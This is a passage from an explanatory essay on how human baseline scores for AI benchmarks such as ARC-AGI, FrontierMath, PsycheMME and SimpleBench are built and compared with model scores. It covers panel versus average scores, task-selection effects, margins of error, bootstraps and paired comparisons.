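Readers can also misunderstand how the steps of an explanation relate to one another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested this with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple mathematics problems. Participants saw a step and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced it. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that people misunderstand how the steps are connected. A rater who finds a model's reasoning easy to follow may therefore still be wrong about what produced the answer.

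The best response is to test the explanation on new items. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that picked the colour that filled its area least densely, when the intended answer was the shape at the bottom of the pile. The two rules give the same answer on that puzzle, but they would give different answers on one with a dense shape at the bottom. If a solver keeps giving the answers its stated rule implies, the rule predicts its later answers well, whether or not the solver used it the first time. The same test works for people, including those who couldn't put their rule into words.

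Changing the items can also reveal a shortcut, without asking the solver to explain its answer. Beger and colleagues had seen models build rules from the numbers that stand for colours, so they replaced those digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" in the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This shouldn't matter to a solver who thinks about shapes, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They take this as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the usual number codes. The experiment was preliminary and doesn't separate the effect of numerical shortcuts from that of an unfamiliar format. The equivalent test for people would be to change the colours, which should make little difference to anyone who has understood the puzzle.

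## Turning many people's results into one figure and comparing it with a model

Whether a study grades answers, reasoning or both, it produces a table of marks with a row for each person and a column for each item. Publishing a baseline requires reducing that table to one number. On the invented five-item test, different methods turned the same fifteen marks into human scores of 53%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The choice of method can matter just as much on real benchmarks.

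### The two human scores for ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same kind of grid puzzle as ConceptARC. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe the second test as harder: people could solve many of the older puzzles almost at once, but needed 2.7 minutes on average for the new ones. Yet ARC Prize's leaderboard credits people with 98% on the first test and 100% on the second, which makes the second look slightly easier.

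The 98% human score on ARC-AGI-1 is the better result of two people who tried its 100 hidden tasks. The other person scored 97%, and between them they solved every task. Two people are too few to show much about how people in general would do, and Chollet and colleagues list the lack of reliable human data among the test's limitations.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested far more people in *H-ARC*, but on the public tasks. They gave 946 crowdworkers up to five random tasks each from the 400 in the public evaluation set, so about ten people tried each task. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved and adequately explained one task chosen at random.

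| Attempts allowed | Average success rate | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Models get two attempts at each task, so the fairest human average to compare with their scores is 60.2%. With the same two attempts, the crowdworkers as a group solved 97.8% of the tasks, almost the same as the best individual's score on the hidden set. A score near 98% could therefore come from one very good solver or from a group of ten ordinary ones who each fail 40% of the tasks.

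Even the average is uncertain, because about a quarter of the participants left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-attempt average would be 55.9% if those who left had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

### How ARC-AGI-2 got its 100%

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 people in 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room and received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Payments came to roughly $90,000 to $110,000, or $14 to $18 per solved task, not counting the room, staff or software. These figures are estimates because Chollet and colleagues count successes by test grid rather than by task, and about a third of the tasks have more than one test grid.

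The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 is a panel score. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation kept a task only if at least two of the roughly nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. It did this to support the claim that people can do every task. The benchmark's home page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, adds that models have the same two-attempt limit.

Those are good reasons for using a panel to choose the tasks, but weaker ones for putting the panel's score beside a single model's on a leaderboard. The foundation had removed every task that would have lowered the panel's score, so the panel would have scored 100% however hard the original tasks were.

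The average is much lower, but there are several averages to choose from.

| Average | Attempts it covers |
|---|---|
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at test grids, including those in rejected tasks |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids, after the foundation had selected the tasks |
| 75% | The same selected tasks, with results combined by task |
| 53% or lower | The 120 semi-private tasks used for models' leaderboard scores |

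The last figure is an estimate from a chart in the technical report that shows an average of about 4.8 solvers per task. Dividing by nine participants gives 53%, and dividing by ten gives 48%. The 75% is much higher partly because the selected tasks include a public training set, where the foundation put the tasks that most people found easy. The organisers have also published an average of 60%, but haven't made clear which tasks it covers.

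All of these averages probably understate what people could achieve if they persisted longer. Chollet and colleagues count viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. People also had a financial reason to skip hard tasks and look for easier ones, as in the later ARC-AGI-3 sessions.

### What the two-solver rule lets through

Suppose a task is so hard that each person has only a one in nine chance of solving it. It might also have several reasonable answers, of which only one counts. If nine people try it independently, the chance that at least two succeed is

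$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9 - 9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8 = 1 - 0.346 - 0.390 = 0.264$$

So about 26% of such tasks would pass the two-solver rule by luck. The tasks that pass also look easier than they are, because the rule keeps only tasks that at least two people solved.

| Each person's chance of solving the task | Chance that at least two of nine solve it | Average share of solvers on tasks that pass |
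|---|---|---|
| 11% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |

If the foundation tested nine new people on the surviving tasks in the first row, the panel's score would fall from 100% to 26%, because only 26% of the tasks would again be solved by at least two people. The average person's score would fall from 26% to 11%.

The number of such tasks in ARC-AGI-2 is unknown. More than 300 of the roughly 1,400 candidates had fewer than two solvers. If all 300 had been tasks that only one person in nine could solve, about 107 others like them would have passed. The real candidates must have varied in difficulty, so this figure is only a rough guide. People averaged near 50% on the scored set, so most of its tasks are probably well within people's reach, and the selection should have raised the average only slightly. A new panel would still be unlikely to score exactly 100%.

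### Team and combined scores on FrontierMath

Which side counted as the winner of a 2025 mathematics competition depended on the same choice between an average and a panel. The competition used problems from FrontierMath, a set of 300, some of which challenge even Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI, a research organisation, brought around 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts to MIT and split them into eight teams (*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*). Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the web and write code, but could not use AI tools. The top three teams won between $400 and $1,000, and other participants received $150.

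Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved gives a combined score of 35% (eight problems). OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), all among those eight. It therefore scored higher than the average team but lower than the eight teams combined.

Epoch AI considers both the average and the combined human score misleading. The average understates what a team with experts in all four of the advanced fields covered could do, because no team had one in every field. The combined score allows people up to eight tries at a problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimates the human score for the competition at about 20% to 30%, which lies between the two figures.

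Extra tries help models as well. On FrontierMath's three main difficulty tiers, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one try and 43% with eight. That 14-point gain is close to the 16-point gap between the average team's score and the combined score of all eight teams. Repeated tries might therefore explain much of the human gap, although eight teams differ more from one another than eight runs of one model do.

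Epoch AI also tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same calculation gave o4-mini about 37%, and it scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition may have been unusually easy for their tier, which reweighting the tiers can't correct.

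There were only 23 problems, so each one counts for more than four percentage points. The model led the average team by less than one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for its 22% score is about 10% to 42%.

A team that reports a panel score for people can calculate one for models too. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about videos of people interacting. On the 72 questions about when to respond to someone, the best of eight commercial models scored 66.7%. At least one of the eight was right on 91.7% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 57.6%, because several models often made the same mistake. People averaged 79.4% on a sample of 35 of these questions, which is 13 points above the best single model and 12 points below the share that at least one model got right.

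### How far an average could be off

PsycheMME's human baseline is a good example for working out a margin of error because Hu and colleagues publish the counts. Five people each answered the same 300 questions, drawn at random from the benchmark's 1,000. They gave 1,279 correct answers out of 1,500, or 85.3%.

If all 1,500 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.853 \times 0.147}{1500}} = 0.018$$

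or ±1.8 points. But five answers to one question aren't independent. On an easy question all five people will probably be right, and on a confusing one most of them may be wrong. In the extreme case, where all five always succeed or fail together, the last four people add no information. The study then has only 300 useful answers, and the margin grows to ±4 points.

Most studies lie between these extremes. If $m$ people answer each item, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's results on the same item, $N$ answers are worth about as much as

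$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between two people's results | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.25 | 750 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 500 | ±3.1 points |
| 1 | 300 | ±4.0 points |

The individual scores are weak evidence for the wider end of this range. They run from 84.3% to 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the answers had been independent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about two points. People who get the same questions right and wrong have similar scores, which would explain the narrow spread, but five scores are too few to be sure. Readers could calculate the correlation directly if they had a table of who got which question right.

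These margins cover the uncertainty from drawing 300 questions but not from choosing five people, who may resemble one another much more than they resemble the public. To find out how other people would do, a team has to test them rather than give the same five people more questions.

Ability seems to have varied widely among the crowdworkers in the ARC-AGI-1 data from LeGris and colleagues. Of these workers, 33.8% solved every evaluation task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had tried five tasks and had the same 64.2% chance of solving each one, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Some people left early after trying only one or two tasks, which explains part of the extra people at both extremes, but probably not most of them.

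A bootstrap can allow for both kinds of variation. The team draws a random sample of its participants, with replacement and equal in size to the original group, and does the same with the items. It then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores give the interval. If several items share a passage or a video, the team should draw them as a group. Hu and colleagues resampled whole video episodes for their models' scores because the 1,000 questions come from only 630 episodes. Even a bootstrap is of little use with five participants, because it can only resample those five.

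### Comparing people and models on the same items

The best model on PsycheMME, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.7%, compared with 84.8% for people. Both figures give equal weight to the benchmark's eight types of question. The model's score comes from all 1,000 questions but the human score comes from only 300, a mismatch that SuperGLUE also had. The model's lead of 0.9 percentage points could easily be due to which questions people were given.

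To see how much it helps to score both on the same items, suppose a person and a model answer one set of 300, with these invented results:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 237 | 27 |
| **Model wrong** | 12 | 24 |

The model scores 88% and the person 83% on the same 300 items. They had the same result on 261 of them, so the five-point difference comes entirely from the other 39, of which only the model got 27 right and only the person got 12 right. If they had answered two separate samples of 300 items, the margin on that difference would be ±5.6 points, so the model's lead could be due to chance.

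A paired comparison uses this information. For each item $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's mark minus the person's, which is 1, 0 or −1. The difference in scores is the mean of these values, and its margin of error is

$$1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and $n$ is the number of items. Here the margin is ±4 points, so the five-point lead is unlikely to be luck. With several people, $d_i$ is the model's mark minus the share of people who got the item right. If the model had several attempts, the team uses its average mark on the item.

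Hu and colleagues used paired comparisons to test how much models rely on video. When they replaced the video with a single image, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 4.3 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 6.3. The interval for its original score was about three points either way. With margins that wide, a fall of 4.3 points between two separate samples would have been barely distinguishable from no change.

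A paired margin still applies only to the people who took part. If the team wants to generalise to others, it has to resample the people too.

### SimpleBench's nine participants

SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Each answered 25 of the 213 questions, according to a description on the website of Tabbit, a browser company. If all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about ±4.8 points.

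Differences between people could make the margin of error much wider. Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of eight points. If each person answers only 25 questions, chance raises the standard deviation of their observed scores to about 11 points. The average of nine such scores then has a margin of about ±8 points, and the team would need about 50 people to reduce it to ±3.

In Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%. Their lead of about three points over people is smaller than either margin. The models do about as well as the nine participants, but the data can't show whether they do better than similar people in general.

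The claim that people were ahead had the same weakness. SimpleBench has crossed out a sentence on its home page saying that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable, whose 81.9% was 1.8 points below the human baseline. Epoch AI, which republishes SimpleBench results, calls that baseline provisional.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

In October 2026 people had a much larger lead on a test of what they can infer from pictures and short videos. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a score of 93.1% for 20 people and 53.6% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test, gives examples in its announcement, *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), including whether two more books would fit on a shelf and which way the wind is blowing a flag.

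The benchmark has 522 tasks, and the published counts imply one human answer to each. The margin of error is about ±2.2 points for people, if their answers were independent, and ±4.1 for the model. Both margins are far smaller than the gap of almost 40 points. But with only one answer per task, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from a hard task or a careless participant.

A bigger concern is that the researchers chose tasks people already agreed on, so human scores will naturally be high. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that passed three rounds of review with unanimous approval. Reviewers rejected most of the others because the answer was plainly visible or because people disagreed on it. Guo and colleagues treat results on tasks about people's thoughts and feelings as agreement with the annotators' judgement, since a narrow group can agree on something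 that isn't universal.

This selection probably explains little of the gap, because the model answered the same 522 tasks. Removing ambiguous questions should help a capable model as well as people, and no review round selected tasks because models failed them. It is fair to conclude that people do much better than GPT-6 Astra on questions of this kind that have a clear answer, but not that people are right 93% of the time about whatever they infer from a scene.

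A model's score also depends on the software used with it. On a subset of 388 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2% to 57.7% with similar software. Both companies have since released newer models, so the gap may have narrowed further.

Participants also said how confident they were. They were unsure about 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of them right, compared with 94.1% of the rest. Letting people skip questions when in doubt would have lost many correct answers.

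### When a model scores above the human figure

The best model in May 2025 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, which is about 115 of the 120 tasks. Members of the public, working in paid 90-minute sessions, solved on average roughly half of the tasks they tried. The gap of more than 40 points is far too large to come from sampling error.

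The result doesn't show whether the model would beat the best people. The average participant tried about 33 test grids, including many from tasks that the foundation later rejected, so the study can't give individual scores for the whole set of 120. The result also doesn't show that the model can solve every puzzle that people can, since at least two people solved each of the five or so tasks that GPT-6.2 missed. To compare models with the human panel's 100%, one would have to take nine models and count the tasks that at least two of them solve.

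Several models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, half a point above the human figure. That figure comes from one strong solver, whose identity and background are unknown. The half-point lead means almost nothing because this person answered a different set of hidden tasks, but the models are about as good as that solver. They are clearly better than the average crowdworker, since their lead over the crowdworkers' 60.2% is so large that the differences between the task sets hardly matter.

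### What to report with a human baseline

To avoid the problems with ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and SimpleBench, readers need details beyond the random-guessing score that *BetterBench* asks for and the test conditions that *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| How many people took part and how the team found them | Readers take nine people's average for the public's |
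| How many items each person answered, and how the team chose them | Readers can't calculate the margin of error |
| How the team combined the results, and how many attempts it allowed | One person's 98% looks comparable with a panel's 100% |
| The average score, even if the headline figure is a panel score | A model that beats most people appears to trail them |
| What counted as an attempt, and how many people skipped items or left | Low effort looks like low ability |
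| Whether the team removed items because of people's or models' results | Selection produces a high or low score |
| The margin of error, and whether it covers items, people or both | A three-point lead looks decisive |
| The model's score on the same items | Luck in the choice of items looks like a difference in ability |

The team should also publish each person's mark on each item, without names. Other researchers can then calculate whichever score they need, as they can with the ARC-AGI-1 data from LeGris and colleagues.

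A paper can cover most of this in a few sentences. PsycheMME, for example, could report that five annotators each answered the same 300 questions, drawn at random from 1,000, and got 85.3% right on average, with individual scores from 84.3% to 86.7%. The margin of error for the choice of questions is between 1.8 and 4 points, and it doesn't cover the choice of people. The paper should then give Gemini 3.6 Flash's score on those 300 questions.
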